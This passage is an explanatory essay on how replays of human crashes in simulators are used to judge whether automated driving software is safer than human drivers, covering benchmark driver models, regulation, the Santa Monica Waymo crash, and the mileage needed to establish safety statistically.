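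The total also depends on the mix of scenes. The researchers selected 17 collisions and 65 near misses from a database of 33 collisions and 497 near misses, aiming to represent the range of human responders. If the selected scenes were typical of the rest, the method would predict about 59 collisions for the whole database, compared with the 33 that occurred. That extrapolation may be unfair to the method, but it shows that the predicted and real totals could have disagreed if the researchers had selected different scenes.

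In the dashboard-camera scenes, the method predicted 40% too few collisions, and crudely assuming that nobody brakes gave a more accurate count. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to how the scenes were selected, since almost four fifths of them were collisions. A model of ordinary drivers will predict too few collisions for drivers chosen because they crashed. Failure records are therefore a poor test of such a model unless researchers add conflicts that ended without a collision.

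Generated crashes need a similar comparison. In *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023) built a model that produces rear-end crashes from four causes: a driver looks away from the road, follows too closely, brakes less hard than the car allows, or is too sleepy to react. They compared the generated crashes with 103 real ones from GIDAS, a German database of investigated accidents, mainly on how abruptly the vehicles changed speed on impact.

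Comparing the generated crashes directly with those in GIDAS would have been misleading, because GIDAS includes only crashes in which someone was injured, whereas the model also generates minor bumps. By one estimate that Bärgman and colleagues cite, 70–75% of rear-end crashes cause only property damage. They therefore adjusted the generated crashes to mimic the severities in GIDAS, and concluded that the model was a reasonably good crash generator. Some adjustment was unavoidable, but the more closely researchers fit generated crashes to a database, the less a match with it proves.

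Both of these tests concern human drivers and the physics of collisions. A simulator can pass them and still misrepresent how an automated car's sensors and software behave. To test that, engineers have to run the same software through the same situation in a real vehicle and in the simulator, then compare the results.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

In a conventional simulator, engineers build the roads, vehicles and sensors by hand. Learned simulators use neural networks trained on recorded drives. Some turn a recording into a three-dimensional scene and produce the camera images or laser readings a car would have captured from a slightly different position. Others, called world models, generate video directly. Still others control the surrounding drivers.

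Unlike older replays, such simulators can produce sensor data for the software's car after it leaves the recorded path, and the simulated traffic can react to the car. The images also contain glare, clutter and odd objects that hand-built scenes tend to lack, which makes them a harder test for the software that interprets them.

Developers often measure realism by comparing the statistics of generated footage with those of real footage. The Fréchet video distance, for instance, uses a neural network to reduce each clip to a set of numbers, then measures how far the numbers for the generated clips are, as a group, from those for the real ones. A good score means that the generated clips resemble real ones as a group, but a clip can look real and still show the other car in the wrong lane. For safety work, it seems more informative to run the driving software on a recorded drive and its generated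 copy, and check whether the software detects the same objects at the same moments and brakes at the same points in both.

Even this test is most informative about ordinary driving, because most recordings are of ordinary driving. A replay covers the seconds before a crash, when the software may be swerving far from the recorded path and the simulator has few real examples to learn from. Zhang and colleagues identified another problem, which is that a world model has to reproduce what really happened next and not just something plausible. For crashes like those in Chandler, a police file is often the only surviving record. A learned simulator can add convincing traffic to the junction, but it can't recover missing facts, such as whether there was a van in the way.

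Roy-Singh and colleagues do not yet include the uncertainty of neural reconstructions and learned road users in their collision probabilities, but they hope to in future work.

### What regulators require

Regulators have begun to ask for evidence that a simulator is credible. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers that use virtual tests to validate the tools.

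UN News (2026) describes the credibility criteria as strict, but they leave much to judgement. Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* summarises a draft of the UN's parallel technical regulation, which requires manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose, limitations, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of accuracy and requires only that quality be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so has an interest in such rules, but accepts that it is very hard to compare the accuracy of different simulators.

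Shortly before the vote, a proposed amendment added a paragraph on documenting the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The UN is also preparing official guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets explanations and examples beside the text of the rules, including the rules on the credibility of simulation. The same page reports on a UN session where the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained the general approach. The regulations rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and later monitoring than on tests with a pass mark.

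The EU rules are more specific about uncertainty. A manufacturer has to estimate the critical inputs by robust methods, such as repeated measurement, and give a distribution or confidence interval for parameters it can't determine exactly. It also has to quantify the uncertainty from its modelling assumptions, for instance by comparing different models. For a replay, that could mean running the same crash in two simulators. The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. Authorities can audit the handbook or run their own physical tests.

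British engineers have started to work out what such a handbook should contain. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) covers simulated sensors. It calls for evidence that a sensor model is credible within the particular simulator that uses it, so good results in one simulator do not automatically carry over to another.

The nearest example of an engineering standard with concrete tests is the virtual testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their safety ratings. It scores how closely simulated results match physical tests, and adds random physical spot checks. The virtual sensors must have the same positions and viewing angles as the real ones, but manufacturers may assume perfect perception, and the simulated control software only has to be "similar" to the car's. This may be reasonable for a rating that also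 includes physical tests. But in a replay where the outcome depends on when the software detects a pedestrian, assuming perfect perception would leave that detection untested.

These requirements apply to evidence that manufacturers submit for approval or a rating, not to replays of old crashes that a company publishes on its website. Even in an approved simulator, the crash being replayed may have been reconstructed badly.

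### When a rough simulator is good enough

Scanlon and colleagues respond to many of these worries by pointing out that Waymo's software made no emergency manoeuvre in 72 of the 84 Chandler simulations that ended without a collision. It avoided the conflict by obeying traffic rules, keeping its distance or slowing down early. They argue that if gentle braking was enough in the simulation, the software might still have avoided the crash with less time to react, because it could have braked harder.

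The earlier example of the red-light runner supports them. The software braked gently four seconds before the collision would have happened, and the other car passed 10 metres clear. If the software had detected the other car only two seconds before, the same gentle braking would have delayed its own car by about an eighth of a second, and the cars would have collided. But its car would still have been 36 metres from the crossing point, and could have stopped in about 28 metres with the hard braking of the first example. The details matter even less when the software replaces the red-light runner, because a car that waits at the red light prevents the crash whether the other driver was doing 38 mph or 45.

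The argument fails when the simulator's errors make the crash look easy to avoid. Suppose a van hid the red-light runner until one second before the collision. The software's car would be 18 metres from the crossing point, and even with hard braking it would get there at about 27 mph and hit the other car. If the reconstruction leaves out the van, the replay shows the same gentle braking as before. Gentle braking in a replay is therefore weak evidence that the software was given a realistic view.

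It also assumes that the software perceives what it needs to. A car must detect a red light to obey it, and a simulator that models only average sensor performance will not show the rare approach to an intersection where the car misses the light.

The argument also doesn't help with the 16 responder conflicts in Chandler that required hard braking or a swerve. A few tenths of a second or a couple of metres can decide the outcome of these conflicts, so they need the most accurate reconstructions. They are also where a skilled driver has the best chance of doing better than an ordinary one.

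## Which human the AI is compared with

In the 16 Chandler conflicts that needed an emergency response, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions. Whether 12 is a good score depends on which human the software is compared with, and there are three candidates. The first is the drivers who crashed, who avoided none of the 16 collisions. The second is a driver picked at random from everyone on the road and put in the same situations, who may be alert, tired or looking at a phone. The third is an ideal driver who is always sober and always watching the right part of the road.

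The claim that an AI is safer than the people it would replace is about ordinary drivers. Most of the driving replays described so far compare the AI with the driver who crashed, because that driver's result is already on record. An ordinary driver's result in the same situation has to come from a model or an experiment.

### Why another human would often succeed

Suppose drivers crash in one of every 1,000 conflicts of a certain kind. Researchers pick one of these crashes and put 1,000 other drivers in the same situation. If all such conflicts are equally difficult, about 999 of those drivers will avoid the crash without any technology. An AI that avoids 99% of such crashes would therefore be ten times as likely to crash as the people it replaces.

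Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A very bad result usually involves some bad luck, which tends not to recur, so the next result is likely to be closer to average. For example, crashes at accident black spots often fall after an unusually bad year even if nobody changes the road. The effect also occurs in radiology, where radiologists who reread scans with missed cancers find some of those cancers.

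Real conflicts vary in difficulty, which weakens the effect. Suppose drivers face 100,000 conflicts, of which 99,900 are easy and 100 are hard. They crash in one in 1,000 of the easy conflicts and half of the hard ones, so the failure record contains about 100 easy crashes and 50 hard ones. New drivers would avoid nearly all of the easy crashes and about 25 of the hard ones, for a prevented share of 83%. An AI with a prevented share of 80% would do slightly worse than the new drivers.

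Let p be the chance that an ordinary driver crashes in a given conflict. If new ordinary drivers face the replayed failures, the fraction in which they crash will in general be the average of p² over all conflicts divided by the average of p. This fraction can't be calculated from the failure record because each event happened only once, so even a complete count of crashes and conflicts gives only the average of p, not how much p varies between conflicts.

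Nuro's study gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. The software had 77 fewer collisions than the original drivers, but the modelled human responders also had 35 fewer. Some of the 35 may come from errors in the responder model, which also predicted too few collisions elsewhere.

The effect is strongest when something unusual about the driver caused the crash. Most drivers don't run a red light or drift out of their lane on a given trip, so randomly chosen replacement drivers would probably have avoided nearly all of the Chandler crashes that began that way.

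### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo uses a model of an ideally attentive driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Scanlon and colleagues describe it as a consistent, always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population". Only its attention is idealized, and its reactions and braking are based on those of real drivers who were watching the road.

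Older models often use the same fixed reaction time for every driver, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that people respond faster when a situation is more urgent. In experiments where the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and differences between the test situations explained 88% of the variation. It is also often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. For example, a driver may see a car approaching on a side road long before it becomes apparent that the car isn't going to stop.

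The model therefore ties the response to the moment when events depart from what a driver would expect. For a car that brakes unexpectedly, the procedure is as follows:

1. People watching a video of the conflict mark the first surprising evidence, such as brake lights on an open road. Brake lights on the way to a red signal don't count, because the driver behind expects them.
2. They mark when the evidence becomes conclusive, which here means that the car ahead is growing in the driver's view at 0.05 radians per second.
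3. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time, and the formula is: response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

Under the formula, a driver responds after 0.63 seconds to a danger that is clear at once, and after about 1.6 seconds to one that takes two seconds to become clear. The formula comes from 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers had removed events in which the driver was looking away, was drowsy or never responded.

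They then compared its predictions with four driving-simulator experiments. In the most urgent one, drivers took 1.04 seconds on average and the formula predicted 0.94. In the one that developed most slowly, they took 3.16 seconds and the formula predicted 2.36. The model may therefore be too quick in slow conflicts, which would make it harder for the software to outperform.

For Chandler, Waymo used similar formulas for other types of conflict. Once the modelled driver responds, braking builds up to 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds. These figures are also based on human crashes and near-crashes. Waymo also simulated braking combined with a swerve to either side.

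Researchers know less about how drivers choose between braking and swerving than about how fast they react. Earlier experiments had mostly measured timing, so Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) ran a simulator study of that choice in *Looking for an out*. Reactions can also involve more than a single delay. According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers who face an oncoming car tend to notice it, then wait while its path is uncertain before they act.

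Until the conflict begins, the simulated car does exactly what Waymo's software did, at the same speed and in the same position. Then NIEON, the modelled human, takes over. This is a sensible way to isolate emergency reactions, and Scanlon and colleagues are clear that they test nothing else. But the modelled human therefore benefits from anything the software did well on the approach and is hampered by its mistakes.

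In one Chandler case, this made the modelled human do worse than the driver who crashed. The real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit when another car turned left across the road. The model started at the software's speed, which was exactly the limit, and did not brake in time to slow down. The estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the original crash.

### Twelve collisions avoided against ten

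NIEON avoided 10 of the 16 collisions and removed 84% of the serious injury risk in the original crashes, while the software avoided 12 and removed 93%.

The difference of two collisions is very weak evidence that the software is safer than the model. The software's four collisions were all among the model's six, so their outcomes differed in only two conflicts. If a coin toss had decided which one avoided a collision in each of those conflicts, the software would have avoided both collisions a quarter of the time.

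The injury results are more persuasive. All six conflicts in which the modelled human collided involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and the software had a lower injury risk in every one. Chance alone would favour the software in all six only once in 64 tries. One explanation fits all six conflicts, which is that the software responded earlier. In three of them, the modelled human had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. The software reduced the injury risk to 7% of the original, and the modelled human reduced it to 16%.

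Still, the six cases are similar conflicts with the same software in the same simulator, so they are closer to one finding repeated six times than to six independent findings. If Waymo's formula for left turns makes the modelled human respond a little too late, it does so in all six. The model also uses one predicted response time per conflict, although some attentive drivers would have reacted sooner and others later. However, the researchers handicapped the software by assuming unusually slow processing in every part of the system. The results support the view that Waymo's software reacts sooner than a typical attentive driver when someone turns left in front of it, but they don't show how it compares with a person who drives the whole trip.

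Scanlon and colleagues do not simulate an ordinary driver, though they place one on a conceptual scale somewhere between the drivers who crashed and NIEON. They suggest that future studies could put NIEON in the original driver's car at the original speed, which would show how many of the deaths attention alone might have prevented.

### "Competent and careful" drivers in regulation

Regulators also need a human to compare the system with. In 2021 the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that such a system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and that the regulation uses models of a skilled, attentive human driver to judge which collisions are preventable.

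The regulation calls its model drivers "competent and careful". *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets careful as noticing risks in time and competent as handling the car very well in critical situations. It also warns that a driver can be too careful, which would make an automated car so cautious that it is of little use as transport.

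In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested the regulation's two models against real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which a slower car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from each event, then let each model respond in the driver's place.

The model that the regulation lists first detects a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Of the 34 events where it braked, it braked later than the real driver in 27, with a median delay of half a second, and it crashed in three. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the model's reaction time is the same however fast the other car is moving.

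The other model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. It never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, and that the second may be too careful.

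Selection works in the opposite direction here, since the sample includes only events in which the driver succeeded. Another driver might have failed in some of them, so a realistic model could crash occasionally. But only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes. At that rate, 38 events would include about 0.2 crashes, so selection probably doesn't explain the model's three.

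These errors matter for approval. If the first model crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable, so an automated car could be excused for a crash that a real driver avoided. The second model could brake so early that it avoids crashes no human could, and an automated car could then be faulted for failing to avoid them. A developer who replays a set of cut-ins could pass against one official careful-driver model and fail against the other. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulation to estimate how often a skilled and attentive driver would be unable to avoid a collision, but leaves open whether its driver model is appropriate.

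Olleja and colleagues recommend models that account for urgency, and mention NIEON as one to consider. Even a much better model of emergency braking would leave out how a careful person drives before the emergency. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that virtual testing centres on avoiding collisions and has no comprehensive way to judge good driving. This issue became a public dispute after a crash in California.

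### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica. It then turned left onto 24th Street, where five cars were queuing in the oncoming lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue, on the side facing away from Waymo's lane, and quickly crossed the road through the gap behind a large SUV.

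The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A Waymo employee in Michigan who assists the cars remotely called the emergency services.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model". Waymo says this difference demonstrates its software's safety benefit.

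The unnamed model in the statement is very probably NIEON. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* preserves the statement's link on the words "peer-reviewed model", which leads to a Waymo post on safety benchmarking from September 2022, the year Waymo introduced NIEON.

At 8.3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 1.1 metres of braking to slow from 17 to 14 mph, and about 3 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A car doing 17 mph covers the difference in a quarter of a second. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its software began braking about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have. That is plausible for a computer, since NIEON's formula for rear-end conflicts never gives a response time under 0.63 seconds. But as The Robot Report pointed out, the claim was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released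 a video.

Approach speed mattered at least as much. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. If the Waymo car had been going 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. A human with a response time of 0.63 seconds would also have stopped in time from about 13 mph. If Waymo used NIEON, the modelled human could not have approached at 13 or 15 mph, because NIEON gives the human the same speed as the software.

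In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, automated-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman argued that a careful and competent human would have avoided the emergency stop by adjusting to the chaos of the school drop-off or taking another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

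Waymo's car may have been within the speed limit. The NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car may have kept to the lower limit too. Allowing 5 metres for braking, it had about 7 metres in which to go from 15 to 17 mph, which takes only gentle acceleration. So Newton's inference in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, doesn't follow from the published figures. But a driver who had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet would probably not have hit the girl.

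It is also unclear how ordinary drivers behave on that street. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that many humans exceed the limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. The software could compare well with an ordinary driver who speeds past the school but badly with a careful one who slows down. Measuring how fast people drive there during drop-off would help show how common each type is.

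The federal investigations appear to be unfinished as of early December 2026. When the NTSB released its preliminary account in March, it had not yet determined the probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, opened its own investigation on 28 January. It is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution given the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the scene (NHTSA, 2026). In November, NHTSA opened another inquiry, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, but it concerns school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

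### Knowing how the event ends

Koopman's criticism is open to the objection that it relies on hindsight. Once people know that a child ran into the road, 17 mph can seem careless, even though many drivers pass schools at that speed without incident. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know.

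The criticism could still be right, because the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars were there before the girl appeared. Researchers could test it by showing drivers a video of the approach that stops before she emerges and asking how fast they would go.

Hindsight can also affect a model such as NIEON. The people who mark the first surprising moment in a video know that a conflict is coming, so they may spot signs that a driver would have missed. If they mark the moment too early, the modelled human responds too early, which makes the comparison harder on the software. For the rear-end conflicts, two people marked each video and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. This catches one person's slips, but both people knew a conflict was coming and could make the same mistake. A disagreement below the 0.3-second threshold could also be as large as the quarter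 of a second at issue in Santa Monica.

The best-known case of people replaying an emergency with advance knowledge comes from the investigation of US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, the plane hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. To find out whether the crew could have reached a runway instead, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had pilots fly the same situation in a simulator.

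The pilots in the simulator knew what was going to happen and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They landed successfully in 8 of the 15 usable runs. That success rate makes the real crew's decision not to try for a runway look worse than it was, because they first had to work out what had happened and consider their options. When the investigators added a 35-second delay to allow for this, the simulated plane did not get back to the runway. The NTSB's 2010 accident report concluded that landing on the river had given those on board the best chance of survival.

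An AI has the same advantage as those pilots if its replay starts when the engines fail and its only task is to find a runway. It doesn't have to notice the problem or rule out other explanations. The Chandler replays were fairer in this respect, because the software approached each conflict from a distance and had to detect the danger itself.

Humans are harder to test fairly than software, which can run the same crash thousands of times without remembering it. A person can be surprised only once, so each result from an unprepared human requires a new person. In the simulator experiments used to check NIEON's formula, drivers met the same emergency several times, and the researchers used only each driver's first encounter.

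## What a record of failures leaves out

In the earlier example of 100,000 conflicts, ordinary drivers crashed about 150 times, and other ordinary drivers avoided 83% of those crashes in the same situations. But replacing one group of ordinary drivers with another can't make the roads safer. The new drivers avoid about 125 of the old crashes, but they also have about 125 new ones in conflicts that the original drivers handled, and a replay of the 150 crashes leaves those conflicts out.

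### How many new harms would cancel the gain

Let H be the human harm rate, such as deaths per 100 million miles. Let P be the prevented share and N the rate of new harms. An AI leaves a fraction 1 − P of the human harms in place and adds its own, so

harm rate with the AI = H × (1 − P) + N.

Davis's count of crashes prevented and crashes caused can be divided by the miles driven. The AI is then safer only if N, the rate of new crashes it causes, is less than H × P, where H is the human crash rate and P is the share of those crashes the AI would prevent. A replay estimates P, and accident statistics usually supply H, but neither gives any information about N.

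NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US traffic death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles. If software prevented 90% of those deaths, 0.11 would remain. Its death rate would still equal that of human drivers if it caused 0.99 new deaths per 100 million miles.

A company would need to drive about 303 million miles without a new death to show, with 95% confidence, that new deaths are rarer than the break-even rate. At the break-even rate of N = 0.99 new deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of covering n miles without a new death is about e<sup>−Nn</sup>, which falls to 5% at that distance.

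*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes the same kind of calculation for all deaths together. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, n death-free miles give a confidence of C = 1 − R<sup>n</sup> that the true death rate per mile is no higher than 1 − R. At the human rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence requires 275 million death-free miles. The 2025 rate gives about 272 million.

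A company with excellent replay results needs slightly more death-free miles than a company with no replay, because new deaths (those in crashes a human would have avoided) have to stay below a lower limit than total deaths. The replay gives the company one small advantage, since a death in a crash that a human would also have had doesn't count against it. The chance of at least one such death in 303 million miles is about 28%. But someone would have to decide whether a human would have had that crash, which is another counterfactual.

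These figures are minimums, because they assume a perfect run. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for software that does sometimes kill people:

- To estimate a death rate of 1.09 to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.
- To show that their rate is lower than the human one, when it is in fact 20% lower, they would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

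A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion.

A company could shorten the test by using more than 100 cars. According to a message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, 100,000 cars each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. To cover the 303 million miles, 3,000 cars averaging 300 miles a day would need only about 11 months. A large company could run that many cars, but doing so would already be a deployment.

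The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, which is rarely true of driving software. Strigini (2025) notes this assumption in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, while defending the argument as straightforward statistics. If a company updates its software every month, most of the 303 million miles will have been driven by earlier versions.

### When a replay would be enough

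If an AI never caused a new harm, N would be zero, and any prevented share above zero would make it safer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this kind of assumption monotonicity. Epidemiologists often call it "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. Here the risk factor is the human driver, so monotonicity holds if the AI never crashes in a conflict that the human would have handled safely.

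Without that assumption, the best available result is a range. Let h be the share of conflicts in which humans crash and a the share in which the AI does. Tian and Pearl prove that the share of conflicts in which the human crashes and the AI doesn't lies between h − a (or zero, if that is larger) and the smaller of h and 1 − a. A replay estimates exactly this share, since it equals h × P. Solving for a gives

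h(1 − P) ≤ a ≤ 1 − hP.

If humans crash in 100 of 100,000 conflicts and the AI prevents 90% of those crashes in replay, the AI crashes in between 10 and 99,910 of the conflicts. The lower figure assumes no new crashes, and the upper one assumes a crash in every conflict that the humans handled safely. The replay can't rule out the upper figure. Nobody would believe it of real driving software, but only because of what people know about the software from other sources.

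Such outside knowledge can narrow the range, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a general method for doing this when researchers know part of the causal structure. In the example, if other tests showed that the software is safe in 99,000 of the 99,900 conflicts that humans handled, the upper limit would drop to 910, which is still nine times the human total.

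A crash-rate comparison helps more. If software has 70% fewer crashes per mile than people, it must prevent at least 70% of the crashes people have. It could also prevent more than that but have new crashes that make up the difference. If a replay of the same kinds of crashes showed that it prevents 90%, new crashes would occur at 20% of the human rate, which neither the replay nor the crash rate would have revealed alone. Developers could then look for these new crashes and perhaps fix their causes.

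Tian and Pearl also derive a test that can expose a false claim of monotonicity. If the assumption holds, the AI's crash rate can't be higher than the human rate, either overall or for any type of road, weather or manoeuvre, because the assumption applies to every conflict. Software that gets hit from behind more often than human drivers in the same traffic would fail the test, however low its overall crash rate. Passing doesn't prove much, because the software may cause new crashes in every category while preventing more than it causes.

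A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a clear exception to monotonicity. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). A person who had just hit someone would very probably have stayed where they were.

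A replay would probably have missed this harm even if the record had contained a similar crash. The Chandler study, for example, estimated injuries from the speed and angle of impact, so it didn't account for what the software did afterwards. One such case disproves monotonicity but doesn't make N large. N depends on how often software does something like this, and we can't learn that from a record of human crashes.

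The mileage test would also miss some new harms. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes caused by cyberattacks as a possible new risk. Human drivers would kill about 11 people over a billion miles. If a fleet drove that far each year with software that prevented 90% of those deaths, it would save about 10 lives a year. One attack in ten years that killed 100 people would cancel that gain. The fleet would cover its 303 million death-free miles in less than four months, most likely without an attack.

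### How cases drop out of the record

The share of past crashes prevented in replay may also be a poor guide to future crashes, because a case has to meet several conditions before anyone can replay it.

Most records include only failures above a certain severity. According to NHTSA, a crash enters the federal database of fatal crashes only if someone dies within 30 days. If two drivers make the same mistake and only one of them kills somebody, the database contains only that driver's crash. Researchers can't simply use minor crashes in place of the missing cases, because minor and severe crashes often have different causes. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for comparing automated cars with human drivers, advises caution about applying results from one kind of crash to the other.

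Many crashes never reach a database because nobody reports them. The same checklist cites national estimates that fewer than half of all crashes by human drivers in the United States are reported to police, and that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. By contrast, the federal rules in force when the checklist appeared required companies running driverless cars to report any crash with property damage. Comparing all of the AI's crashes with only the police-reported human ones makes H too low, which is unfair to the AI. This affects counts of deaths much less, because the federal database is meant to include every fatal crash.

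Researchers also need enough data to rebuild the event. For *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022) looked for motorway crashes in which a driver hit a braking car from behind without braking first. They found 46 in GIDAS, the German crash database, but only seven had a detailed reconstruction of the seconds before impact, which was too few to test anything on. Well-documented crashes may also be unusual, because cars with data recorders tend to be newer and streets with cameras are probably busier.

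Limiting the replay to the system's operating domain removes more cases, as it did in Chandler, and the human death rate then has to come from the same roads. The national figure of 1.10 covers all roads and includes motorcycles and heavy lorries. The rate also varies widely between states. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 were 1.50 in Arizona and 0.57 in Massachusetts. If the system prevented 90% of those deaths, the break-even rate for new deaths would be 1.35 in Arizona, where a company would need about 222 million death-free miles, and 0.51 in Massachusetts, where it would need about 584 million.

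The human fatality rate also changes over time. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of the year, down from 1.05 in the first half of 2025. As human-driven cars get safer, an AI has to cause fewer new deaths to remain safer than they are.

Finally, developers choose which cases to publish, as Aurora did when it picked crashes that had led to large court judgments. Readers can adjust for a selection rule that a company states, but not for cases that it replayed but did not publish.

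All these filters apply to crashes, but far more events are missing from a record of failures because they ended well. According to Olleja and colleagues, the SHRP2 study of everyday driving covered 3,958 driver-years and captured 125 rear-end crashes, or about one for every 32 years of driving. Between those crashes, drivers braked for queues, gave way to people who had misjudged a gap and recovered from their own lapses.

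Collections of near-crashes include some of these successes, but mainly the dramatic ones. Analysts usually find near-crashes by searching the recordings for hard braking or for vehicles that came very close. Such a search would miss a driver who sees children near a school and eases off the accelerator. *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Olleja, 2024) distinguishes between avoiding an imminent crash and avoiding the conflict in the first place. Software that brakes well in emergencies but anticipates trouble poorly would get into more conflicts than people do, and a replay that starts with the humans' conflicts would not include the additional ones.

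A failure record consists of situations that people find difficult, and software may be strong in exactly those. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, and none of these affects software. The record contains almost no situations that people handle so well that they hardly ever crash. If software performs poorly in some of them, replaying human crashes is a very inefficient way to find out.

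### Emergency braking on three sets of crashes

Work at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Olleja and colleagues tested automated emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to, on three sets of rear-end crashes. One set consisted of 134 real motorway crashes from GIDAS. They generated the other two from events in which nobody had crashed:

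- For 131 crashes, they started from near-crashes in SHRP2.
- For 378 crashes, they started from everyday driving that drones had filmed over German motorways. They picked moments when a car braked noticeably with another less than five seconds behind.

To turn a safe event into a crash, they held the following car's speed constant from the moment the car in front began to brake, as if the driver behind were asleep.

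They then tried two braking systems. The basic one brakes when the car is about to lose its last chance of stopping in time. The other also waits until the driver could no longer comfortably swerve around the car in front, to avoid braking for drivers who are about to overtake. The researchers also ran both systems on the original safe events, with the drivers' own braking restored, and counted how often each system intervened anyway.

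| Source of the crashes | Avoided by the basic system | Avoided by the system that considers steering | Interventions in the original safe events |
|---|---|---|---|
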